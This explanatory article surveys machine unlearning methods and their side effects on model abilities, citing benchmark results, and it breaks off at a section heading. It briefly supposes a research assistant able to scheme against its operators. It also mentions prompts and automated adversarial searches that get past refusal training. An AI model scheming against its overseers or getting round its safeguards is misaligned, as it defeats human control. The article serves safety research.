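# Side effects of unlearning and their cost to AI research assistants

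## What unlearning does and how its side effects are counted

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing chosen knowledge or skills from a trained AI model while keeping the rest. Early work addressed the concerns of regulators and rights holders, such as deleting a person's private data or a copyrighted novel from a model. Later work turned to safety, because language models trained on much of the public internet pick up material on pathogens and malware. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can often get round that training with clever prompts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that removal holds up better because the knowledge is no longer in the model for a prompt to extract.

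A neural network does not store each kind of knowledge separately, so removing one can damage others. If a laboratory removes an AI research assistant's ability to break into computers, manipulate people and scheme against its operators, the assistant may also lose some of its research ability. A loss of one or two per cent would be a small sacrifice for the added protection, but hardly anyone would choose removal if the loss were a third.

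### The forget set, the retain set and the line between them

Unlearning starts from two collections of text or questions, a forget set that represents what the developer wants to remove and a retain set that represents what the developer wants to keep. Suppose a developer wants a model to lose the knowledge of how to make a pathogen more contagious or more lethal, but keep the virology that a vaccine researcher needs. Papers on pathogen enhancement go into the forget set, and texts on vaccine virology go into the retain set. If the model then fails questions about enhancement, that loss is intended. A drop in any other ability, such as vaccine design, algebra or clear writing, is collateral loss.

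*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as though it had trained on the retain set alone. The ideal method would therefore be to retrain from scratch without the forget set, but this is far too expensive for a large language model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets a looser goal: the model should stop memorising the content of the forget set and preserve all other content. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls the second requirement "locality". Nobody can test all other content, so every published figure for collateral loss covers only what researchers chose to test.

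The figure also depends on which knowledge the test writers class as hazardous. Li and colleagues did not want to publish real weapons knowledge, so they wrote questions about its precursors, components and closely related topics. Their biology questions cover reverse genetics (rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence) and the engineering of viral vectors (viruses stripped down to carry genes into cells). Vaccine makers use both techniques, and Li and colleagues concede that viral vectors have large benefits for gene therapy. A developer who follows this scheme would record the loss of help with viral vectors as success, even if a vaccine group that needed the help saw it as collateral damage.

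### Gradient ascent: training in reverse

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to make the observed text more probable. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The prediction loss is the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, and training drives it down. Gradient ascent drives it up, on the forget set only. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, the developer minimises

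$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

The reasoning is that if going downhill on these papers put the knowledge in, going uphill on them should take it out again.

The formula has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls towards minus infinity as the probability shrinks towards zero. Training therefore never reaches a point where it has finished. Zhang and colleagues show in a toy classifier that the push on the correct answer's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model still gives to that answer. This factor rises from 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 to 0.999 when the model has almost forgotten the answer and $p$ is 0.001. Gradient ascent thus pushes hardest on examples the model has already forgotten, and this keeps changing the weights.

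On real language models, gradient ascent leads to what Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model, using TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. When they tried to remove 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best result at the sixth training step, then got drastically worse at everything, including forgetting. The model ended up producing gibberish. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern that a developer could use to decide when to stop.

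The forget texts themselves are a second source of damage. Qiu and colleagues point out that a large share of the tokens in these texts are unrelated to the target knowledge. A paper on pathogen enhancement, for example, is mostly English grammar, statistics and routine instructions for keeping cells alive in a dish. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of all this text, even though the vaccine researcher needs the model to retain nearly all of it.

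### Negative Preference Optimization: the same push with a brake

Zhang and colleagues proposed Negative Preference Optimization, or NPO, as a repair. They took a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers and kept only the worse ones, with the forget set in that role. The loss compares the current model with a frozen copy of the original, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Write $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the fraction of its original probability that a forget text still has, and $\beta$ for a positive constant that the developer chooses. The loss is then

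$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\right].$$

The 1 added inside the logarithm supplies the missing lower bound, so the loss cannot drop below zero however small the probability becomes. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) also attributes the method's stability to this bound, which holds for any finite positive $\beta$.

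In practice the bound works as a brake. The NPO gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, example by example, by a weight

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

The two models agree at the start, so $W$ is 1. If training then cuts the probability of a sentence to a hundredth of its original value, the weight with $\beta = 1$ falls to about 0.02, and the sentence has almost no further effect on training. With $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is still about 0.77, so it barely slows training on that sentence, and as $\beta$ goes to zero NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For a simple logistic model and forget examples that have little in common with each other, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number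 under NPO.

Nothing in the NPO formula specifies which abilities to spare, because the formula does not include the retain set. The sentence about keeping cells alive therefore still loses probability, though more slowly and only up to a point. Zhang and colleagues get their best results by adding an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. With that term, NPO was the only method they tested that removed 10 per cent of the invented authors convincingly, meaning that a statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model's answers from those of a model retrained without those authors, while keeping most of the model's general performance. Giving the retain term more weight always helped general performance. It also helped forgetting up to a point, then made it worse. They set the weight at 5 for removing half of the authors and at 12 for removing 90 per cent.

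Replacing the forgotten answers with "I don't know" also affects unrelated questions, although it seems like a gentler method. Zhang and colleagues observed models trained this way giving the same reply to commonsense questions.

### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning: scrambling the activations

Li and colleagues built Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) to remove whole fields of hazardous knowledge from a model. It works on the model's activations rather than its output probabilities. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer.

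The developer first freezes a copy of the original model and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, a vector of length one that stays the same throughout. The training then feeds forget texts to the model and measures, at one chosen layer, how far the activations are from $\mathbf{u}$ scaled up by a constant $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert^2\right].$$

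Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ stands for the activations at token $t$ in the model under training, and $L_f$ for the number of tokens in the text. Making this small sends every hazardous text to the same large, meaningless point, and the later layers can do little with what arrives. Next come the retain texts, on which the training measures how far the activations have drifted from those of the frozen copy:

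$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t}\left\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\rVert^2\right].$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where a larger $\alpha$ better protects the retained material. Li and colleagues found that changing the weights in only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough.

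Unlike plain gradient ascent or NPO, RMU has built-in protection, but only for material that resembles the retain texts. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers. Li and colleagues had also assembled a retain set of benign biology, but they used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets had little in common, because with similar sets the model tended to relearn what it had just lost. The vaccine researcher's questions look far more like a virology paper than an encyclopaedia entry, so hardly anything in the loss holds their activations in place. Li and colleagues did find that scores in introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, while college biology and the overall average held.

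They had also written chemistry questions, but they did not run unlearning on chemistry because they doubted that the safety gain would outweigh the damage to general ability.

### What the tests measure

Claims about collateral loss mostly rest on a handful of standard tests.

| Test | What it contains |
|---|---|
| WMDP | 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge close to biological, cyber and chemical weapons; after unlearning, a low score is the aim |
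| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from history and law to college biology and virology |
| MT-Bench | Conversations of more than one turn, graded for fluency, helpfulness and following instructions |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to resist a web search |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps |
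| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions |

WMDP and MMLU questions offer four choices, so blind guessing scores 25 per cent, and a model at that level has no knowledge that the test can detect. WMDP measures only knowledge, and Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to combine what it knows into a working weapon.

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its average changes little when a model gets much worse at one of them. If accuracy on virology fell from 50 per cent to 25, the level of random guessing, and the other 56 subjects did not change, the average over subjects would drop by less than half a percentage point.

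Perplexity works without questions. It measures how poorly a model predicts a given text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Higher perplexity means worse prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss per token, so gradient ascent raises perplexity on the forget set, and a researcher can look for side effects by comparing perplexity on vaccine papers before and after unlearning. This comparison detects slight damage that a multiple-choice score would miss, since a model can assign an answer a lower probability and still choose it. But a model with low perplexity on a paper can still get its conclusion wrong, because perplexity measures only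 how well the model predicts the text.

### Alignment tax

In AI safety, the alignment tax is what developers give up to make a system safe. For unlearning, it is the usefulness a model loses compared with the same model before the removal. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. Yudkowsky may have meant something different, since the reading list in EA Forum's *alignment tax* includes a 2017 piece of his on the development time that alignment adds. The term is still ambiguous. LessWrong's *alignment tax* includes developer time, computing power and lost performance, while Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*,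 had already separated performance, cost and date.

Researchers most often state the tax as lost benchmark points. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, ran models with and without a long prompt that showed an assistant being helpful and honest. With the prompt, small models wrote worse code but the two largest wrote better code, so the tax can be negative. A prompt doesn't change the weights, however, and Askell and colleagues warn that stronger interventions may well reduce performance. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed the weights, and their model got worse at reading comprehension and at translation from French. They recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on the original training text, which plays roughly the same role as a retain term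 in unlearning.

People who use a research assistant care more about how many tasks it no longer completes than about how many percentage points it loses, and the second is a poor guide to the first. If a project has 50 steps that must all succeed, and mistakes can't be repaired, an assistant that is 98 per cent reliable per step finishes 36 per cent of such projects. At 97 per cent reliability it finishes 22 per cent, so a one-point drop reduces the number of finished projects by about two in five. A large loss of knowledge can also have no effect on tasks, as when an assistant that has lost all of virology works at a battery laboratory.

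The third unit is months of delay, either in the arrival of the safe model or in the research it produces. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, gives an example of the first kind. The training that turned GPT-3 into an assistant took OpenAI about nine months the first time and would later have taken about three. Leike also suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If the safer model needs two attempts to match what the original did in one, the tax is 100 per cent. He thinks automated alignment research could tolerate a tax of ten or even a hundred times on that measure, since such an assistant is not competing for customers.

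Leike's conversion works for a model that has become somewhat less reliable, but less well for one that is missing knowledge. An assistant whose success rate on a task drops from 50 per cent to 30 can get back to 50 with two independent attempts, provided somebody can recognise the good one. After a drop to 1 per cent, it needs 69. If the knowledge is gone entirely, more attempts won't help unless the assistant can look it up. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge in this way, so whether Leike's tolerance carries over depends on which subjects are affected.

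### Where researchers disagree

One view is that the loss is small. Li and colleagues' averages support this, since general scores hardly changed while scores on hazardous knowledge fell to nearly the level of guessing. Another view, based on the drop in virology scores in the same experiments, is that standard tests miss damage because averaging obscures it or because the tests lack questions that would reveal it. The two views are compatible, because a model can work well for most people and still be badly damaged for a vaccine researcher.

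Others think that how severe the side effects are depends on when the material is removed. They attribute the problem to changing a finished model, and suggest that data filtering, which leaves the chosen material out of training from the start, might avoid much of it.

The remaining position, that removing skills does more harm to a model's other abilities than removing facts, matters most for the research assistant. Barez and colleagues argue that a model can rebuild a dangerous capability by recombining harmless knowledge it kept. A developer who wants the capability gone for good would then have to remove that harmless knowledge too, and research depends on it. They support this with an argument rather than measurements, which come largely from removing facts about invented authors and hazardous biology from models much smaller than today's best. Applying those results to a frontier assistant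 without cyber, persuasion or strategic skill is an inference, and if Barez and colleagues are right, the small-model figures will tend to understate the side effects.

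## The case that removal costs little

People who think removal does little damage argue that well-chosen methods can lower a model's scores on tests of hazardous knowledge almost to the level of guessing, while lowering its scores on other tests by a point or two. They can accept that crude methods ruin a model. Much of the evidence for their claim comes from the 2024 experiment in which Li and colleagues introduced RMU.

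### The WMDP experiment

Li and colleagues worked on Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, three open chat models that were among the best of their size at the time. The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the network's adjustable weights, and the "8x" means that Mixtral combines eight sets of them.

The training alternated between biology and computer security to remove hazardous knowledge of both. The biology forget set consisted of the biomedical papers from PubMed that experts had used to write the WMDP questions. For security, Li and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for terms such as "binary exploitation" and "firewall bypass". They had Mixtral grade each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive hacking content and kept only those that scored 9 or more. Wikitext was the retain set for both fields. The training did not use the WMDP questions, so a low score afterwards means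 that the unlearning carried over from the forget texts to questions about the same subjects.

They compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on random replies and a term that preserves the model's behavior on ordinary text. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set. SSD shrinks weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. Scores below are percentages, except for MT-Bench.

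| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
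| with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

The fairest comparison counts only the points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. By this measure, RMU cut the three models' scores by 79 to 89 per cent on the hazardous subjects and by 2.5 to 4.2 per cent on MMLU. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), so Zephyr's one-point loss amounts to about 140 more wrong answers.

The chemistry scores also suggest that RMU was selective. Nobody had tried to remove chemistry, and Zephyr scored 45.8 on the hazardous chemistry questions both before and after RMU. Mixtral's score fell by half a point and Yi's by 3.2. The older methods lowered Zephyr's score on the same questions by 4 to 12 points, even though they removed less of the biology.

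A small loss would mean little if unlearning had only hidden the model's knowledge, so Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for strings of text that would make Yi answer two dangerous questions, one from each field. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model but still produced gibberish on the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. They also tested Zephyr on 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Its scores were close to those on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

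### What a collapse in fluency looks like

GPT-4 graded the MT-Bench conversations and gave Zephyr with LLMU an average of 1.00, the lowest mark on the scale. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows what such a model can write. The researchers used gradient ascent to make a very small Llama model forget invented authors, then asked what one author's parents did for a living. The original model answered that the father was a mechanic and the mother a florist, while the unlearned model repeated the word "always" over and over. The automatic measures of forgetting gave this reply a perfect score because it had nothing in common with the right answer.

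Zephyr with LLMU still scored 44.7 on MMLU, well above guessing. The test did not require the model to write anything, because Li and colleagues took its answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it scored highest as the next token. A model can keep some of its ability to rank four letters after it has lost the ability to write a sentence. SSD left Zephyr with the lowest MMLU score of the four methods, but much better at conversation than LLMU or SCRUB did. RMU's result is more convincing because it held up on both tests.

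The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods. SCRUB and SSD were developed for image classification, and Li and colleagues note that SCRUB performs poorly when developers lack most of the relevant training data, as Li's team did. But other teams also found a large gap between RMU and cruder methods. In *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025), gradient ascent lowered Zephyr's MMLU score from 58.5 to 40.8. Developers can also screen out bad methods early. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) chose RMU and two other methods for their balance of forgetting and general performance, and dropped a fourth when its models lost fluency in preliminary tests.

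### Losses in neighbouring subjects

The average hides large differences between subjects. Li and colleagues published scores for the four MMLU subjects closest to what they removed. Each cell gives the score before and after RMU.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
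| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

After RMU, Zephyr and Yi scored at about the level of guessing on introductory virology questions, and Li and colleagues say that RMU "unlearns too much". They count college biology as retained, although Zephyr and Yi each lost 4.9 points there, several times their average loss. The computer science results are harder to interpret because that test has only 100 questions, so Zephyr's drop is one question and Mixtral's gain is three. Mixtral kept the most virology knowledge but also the most hazardous biology knowledge.

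Li and colleagues also tested removal on Zephyr with ordinary school subjects, chosen because they are fairly separate from the rest of MMLU. Removing physics lowered the mathematics score from 34.6 to 29.2, and removing economics lowered econometrics from 45.6 to 41.2. Removing law did far more damage, lowering jurisprudence from 71.3 to 37.0. The overall MMLU score fell by 1.5 to 4.1 points, but part of that drop was intended because the average includes the removed subjects.

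A defender of removal could blame the choice of Wikitext as the retain set. Li and colleagues found that RMU worked better without their collections of benign biology and programming texts, but they released the collections in the hope that later methods would use them to be more precise.

They also suggest giving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. A vaccine researcher would then lose only the time it takes to get approval. This works when the danger comes from the user, but if a developer removes cyber and strategic skills because the assistant itself might misuse them, giving trusted staff the original would bring the danger back.

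Their other reservations depend on the subject. They think some biology, such as the history of weapons programmes, is mainly useful for attack, and that a model could lose it with little harm to medicine. They see most security knowledge as equally useful to attackers and defenders. By their reasoning, cyber skill would be one of the more damaging things for a research assistant to lose.

### Later results

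When Li, Wang and colleagues ran RMU again on Zephyr, MMLU fell three points, from 58 to 55, instead of one. Their version also removed slightly more hazardous knowledge, with scores of 29 per cent in biology and 27 in security, so stronger settings may explain part of the difference. Their own method, BS-S, also suppresses the model's confident rewordings of the answers it is supposed to forget. It removed slightly more biology knowledge than RMU and lowered MMLU by four points.

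In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), Tang and Khanna removed only the security knowledge from the same model. They tested several methods with and without an added term that pushes the activations for forget texts away from those for retain texts. The table compares some of their results with those of Li, Wang and colleagues. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, SimNPO is a version of NPO without the frozen copy, and PDU treats unlearning as an optimisation problem with explicit constraints.

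| Method on Zephyr-7B | Measured by | WMDP-Cyber after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Li, Wang and colleagues | 27 | 58 | 55 |
| BS-S | Li, Wang and colleagues | 27 | 58 | 54 |
| NPO | Li, Wang and colleagues | 30 | 58 | 44 |
| GradDiff | Li, Wang and colleagues | 28 | 58 | 43 |
| PDU | Tang and Khanna | 36.6 | 58.1 | 57.2 |
| SimNPO | Tang and Khanna | 28.9 | 58.1 | 52.6 |
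| SimNPO with the added term | Tang and Khanna | 26.0 | 58.1 | 52.2 |

PDU lost less than a point, but the model kept about 60 per cent of the margin by which its security score had exceeded guessing. The methods that brought the security score to 30 or below lost between 3 and 15 points. Tang and Khanna also list RMU at 57.1, but they took this figure from the original release, so it is not a second measurement.

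Another of their comparisons shows only small losses, but it does not measure the damage that unlearning itself does. They used SimNPO, with and without the added term, to make a Llama model with 3 billion parameters unlearn invented authors. Adding the term lowered none of 13 general measures of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions by more than 3.7 points. Any damage that SimNPO does on its own is present in both models, so the comparison cannot show it.

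The best recent result for the view that removal has few side effects comes from *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which describes a way to redirect a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. On Zephyr, this lowered the WMDP-Cyber score from 43.1 to 26.5 and the MMLU score from 58.9 to 58.05. Strictly speaking, this is suppression rather than unlearning, because anyone who controls the weights can run the model without the redirection.

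There is less evidence on newer models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares a new method with RMU on Llama-3-8B and Yi-34B. The new method removed more knowledge of both hazardous subjects and preserved slightly more of the MMLU score, but both models still scored below their originals. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports scores close to guessing on hazardous questions and a higher MMLU score than "aggressive" methods. Those methods can lower MMLU by 15 points, so outscoring them is a much weaker claim than staying within two points of the original model.

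### Whether the price is low because the removal is shallow

RMU changes weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it may hide knowledge more than remove it. To test this, they applied an early version of the method to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based. When they then retrained the model on the security forget texts, its score on the hazardous questions recovered. They regard this as a problem for models with public weights, since a company that keeps its weights private can unlearn just before release.

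Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, tested twelve methods on Llama-3-8B and had the models write out their answers to the WMDP questions. As judged by a separate language model, the correct answer appeared in 70 per cent of the original model's replies, 16 per cent after RMU, and 0 per cent after TAR, a relative of RMU built to withstand retraining. But TAR did markedly worse than RMU on arithmetic and on following instructions. RMU had the best overall balance of the twelve methods, perhaps partly because it leaves more knowledge in place. If so, a developer who wants removal to survive retraining should expect to lose more than one or two points on other tasks.

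### What the small losses leave open

Fan and colleagues also ran NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, a newer and larger model than Zephyr. The two versions had similar MMLU scores, 72 and 76 per cent, but on the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, where the model has to write out its solution, the RMU version scored 90 per cent and the NPO version scored zero. This contrast supports the claim that the choice of method matters a great deal. It also shows that a good MMLU score alone cannot establish that a model still works, and most of the later results on Zephyr include no other general test. Both Qwen versions had undergone unlearning, so the comparison does not show how much RMU lowered Qwen's scores.

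The MMLU figures are also averages, and neither MMLU nor MT-Bench tests whether a model can carry a research project from question to result.

The largest models here with scores before and after unlearning, Yi-34B and Mixtral, date from 2023. GPT-4, which Li and colleagues included as an upper bound, scored 83.4 on MMLU, compared with Yi's 72.6, and today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4. The three original results also show no trend that would help predict the loss in such a model, since Yi lost two points while Zephyr and Mixtral lost about one each. It is therefore an inference that a frontier research assistant would lose similarly little.

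## The case that standard tests miss much of the loss

Virology and computer security, two subjects that RMU damaged badly, make up only 1.9 per cent of MMLU. A count by subject in *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) gives them 166 and 100 questions, out of the 14,079 reported in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Suppose a model's accuracy dropped by 30 points in both. Its total would fall by

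$$30 \times \frac{166+100}{14{,}079} \approx 0.57 \text{ points}.$$

If the 57 subjects counted equally, the average score would drop by 1.05 points. Both figures are within the one or two points that people cite as evidence that removal does little damage. The total also weights subjects by their number of questions, regardless of how much a user needs them. Professional law has 1,534 questions, so a 30-point drop there would lower the total about nine times as much as the same drop in virology.

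Zephyr's results follow this pattern. When Li and colleagues applied an early version of RMU to Zephyr, its MMLU total fell by 1.5 points. The two subjects account for about 62 of the lost correct answers, or 0.44 of a point. The other 150 or so came from the remaining 55 subjects, and the total doesn't show which ones.

MMLU's virology questions are also a poor measure of virology knowledge. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 100 of them and found errors in 57, most often a wrong answer marked as correct. The best models of the time scored about 60 per cent on the whole sample and about 90 per cent on the questions without errors. Guessing earns 25 per cent, so on the whole sample only about 35 points separate a model that knows no virology from the best models.

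### Writing new questions for each unlearned model

Publishing the subject scores separately would solve the averaging problem, but a fixed test can only find damage in the subjects it covers. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, wrote new questions for each unlearned model instead. They were looking for what they call knowledge holes, and a question has to meet four conditions to count as one:

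1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. Nothing in the forget set supplies the answer.

The fourth condition strictly separates collateral loss from intended loss. If a paper in the forget set happens to explain what COVID-19 is, even a plain, harmless question about COVID-19 does not count toward collateral loss.

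Ko and colleagues' first set of questions covers what they call adjacent knowledge. For RMU, they took 200 texts from the biology forget set and had a language model write five questions about terms in each. They told it to ask about safe, general biology that any language model should know, preferably from the boundary between general biology and expert virology, with "What is cytomegalovirus (CMV)?" as one example. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then discarded invalid questions and any that could be answered from a text in the forget set. Only 105 of the 1,000 questions remained. They think the rejection rate was so high because biomedical papers contain a lot of benign text. A vaccine researcher would probably want answers to many of the discarded questions too, so the set leaves out some of the knowledge she could lose.

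They also tested three other methods on Mistral-7B, using 50 harmful samples about subjects such as drugs and weapons as the forget set. These samples led to 200 questions, of which 161 were kept. A text about building a pipe bomb, for example, might lead to a question about how farmers use potassium nitrate.

GPT-4o mini graded all the answers from 1 to 10. A grade of 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish.

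### What happened on the adjacent questions

Ko and colleagues tested RMU using the unlearned Zephyr that Li and colleagues had released. Its average grade on the adjacent questions was 4.50, compared with 7.85 for the original model, and 45.7 per cent of its answers got the lowest grade, which none of the original model's answers did. After unlearning, the MMLU score fell from 0.585 to 0.574 and the MT-Bench score from 7.26 to 6.96. Scores barely changed on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

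The other three methods did similar damage. GAKL is gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model's output on the retain set, and NPOGD is NPO with ordinary training on the retain set. Each cell with an arrow gives the score before and after unlearning.

| Method | Adjacent questions, average grade | Adjacent answers with the lowest grade, after | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
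| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 0.535 → 0.512 | 6.70 → 5.08 |
| GAKL | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 0.535 → 0.516 | 6.70 → 5.49 |
| NPOGD | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 0.535 → 0.536 | 6.70 → 6.04 |

NPOGD is the clearest case against relying on MMLU, because the score rose slightly while almost a third of the adjacent answers became useless. MT-Bench scores reflected more of the damage. They dropped by 0.7 to 1.6 points for these three methods, and a careful developer would have noticed that something was wrong with the LLMU model. TruthfulQA scores were misleading. They rose after all three methods, from 0.560 to 0.607 for LLMU, probably because the test's 817 questions had served as the retain set. A test is a poor measure of collateral loss if the training has protected its questions.

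Defenders of removal can point to when the damage occurred. After 600 training steps, LLMU had cut harmful replies to 4 per cent, and the average adjacent grade was still 7.01. By step 740 the harmful replies had stopped, but the adjacent grade had dropped to 3.45. Nearly all the measured damage to adjacent knowledge therefore occurred while LLMU was removing the last few harmful replies. A developer who could accept those replies could have stopped at step 600 with much less damage, at least on these questions, but that isn't an option for one who wants to be sure that a dangerous skill is gone.

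### The 98.7 per cent figure

The most striking number in Ko and colleagues' abstract is that up to 98.7 per cent of test questions drew irrelevant or nonsensical answers. It comes from a second set of questions, which they call latent. They trained a question-writing model by reinforcement learning, a method that repeats whatever earns a reward, and rewarded it when the unlearned model failed. For a question $q$ and a reply $r$, the main part of the reward was

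$$J(q,r) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \text{ is not a valid question} \\ 10 & \text{if } q \text{ is valid and } r \text{ is gibberish} \\ c(q,r) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ runs from 0 to 9 and is higher for worse replies. Smaller bonuses encouraged variety in wording and meaning.

Ko and colleagues then kept only the questions that had scored 10. For RMU there were 1,627 of these, and filtering for validity, overlap with the forget set and repetition left 75. The unlearned model got the lowest grade on 74 of them (98.7 per cent). But the grader had already judged the model's replies to all these questions to be gibberish, so a figure close to 100 was almost guaranteed, and it does not measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

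Their own results show that a successful search reveals little about the extent of the damage. At step 400, the LLMU model still gave harmful replies to 54 per cent of the forget prompts, and none of its adjacent answers had the lowest grade. Yet the search found a set of questions on which the model's average grade was 1.71.

The latent questions are more useful examples. RMU's failures were on questions close to virology, such as the limits of the World Health Organization's influenza surveillance and how cholera bacteria survive in the environment. The original Zephyr answered such questions well, with an average grade of 7.75. For the other methods, the search also found everyday questions, such as how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, which the GAKL model answered by repeating the word "here".

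The adjacent questions are much stronger evidence because Ko and colleagues wrote them without seeing the unlearned model's replies. But the 45.7 per cent failure rate applies only to questions near the boundary of the removed subject, and users differ in how often they ask such questions. If they made up one in fifty of a materials scientist's questions, she would lose about one answer in a hundred, while a virologist who asked little else would lose almost half.

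The sample is also only 105 questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 55 per cent. The grader is itself a language model, and Ko and colleagues checked it against other graders only for LLMU. In that check they updated all the model's weights at a lower learning rate, instead of training a small add-on as in the main experiments, and repeated the unlearning three times. Three OpenAI models graded the replies and agreed closely, giving the lowest grade to between 21 and 24 per cent of adjacent answers. The average adjacent grade fell from 7.33 to 5.24, while the MT-Bench score fell only from 6.70 to 6.62, so this milder version of LLMU did damage that MT-Bench missed. The damage varied a great deal between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2 in the adjacent grade. RMU was tested on one released model with one grader, but a grading error seems unlikely to explain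 its result, since many of the bad answers are strings of unconnected words that anyone would mark down.

Ko and colleagues probed only these two small models, so applying the failure rates to a frontier research assistant is an inference.

### Why a harmless question gets a nonsense answer

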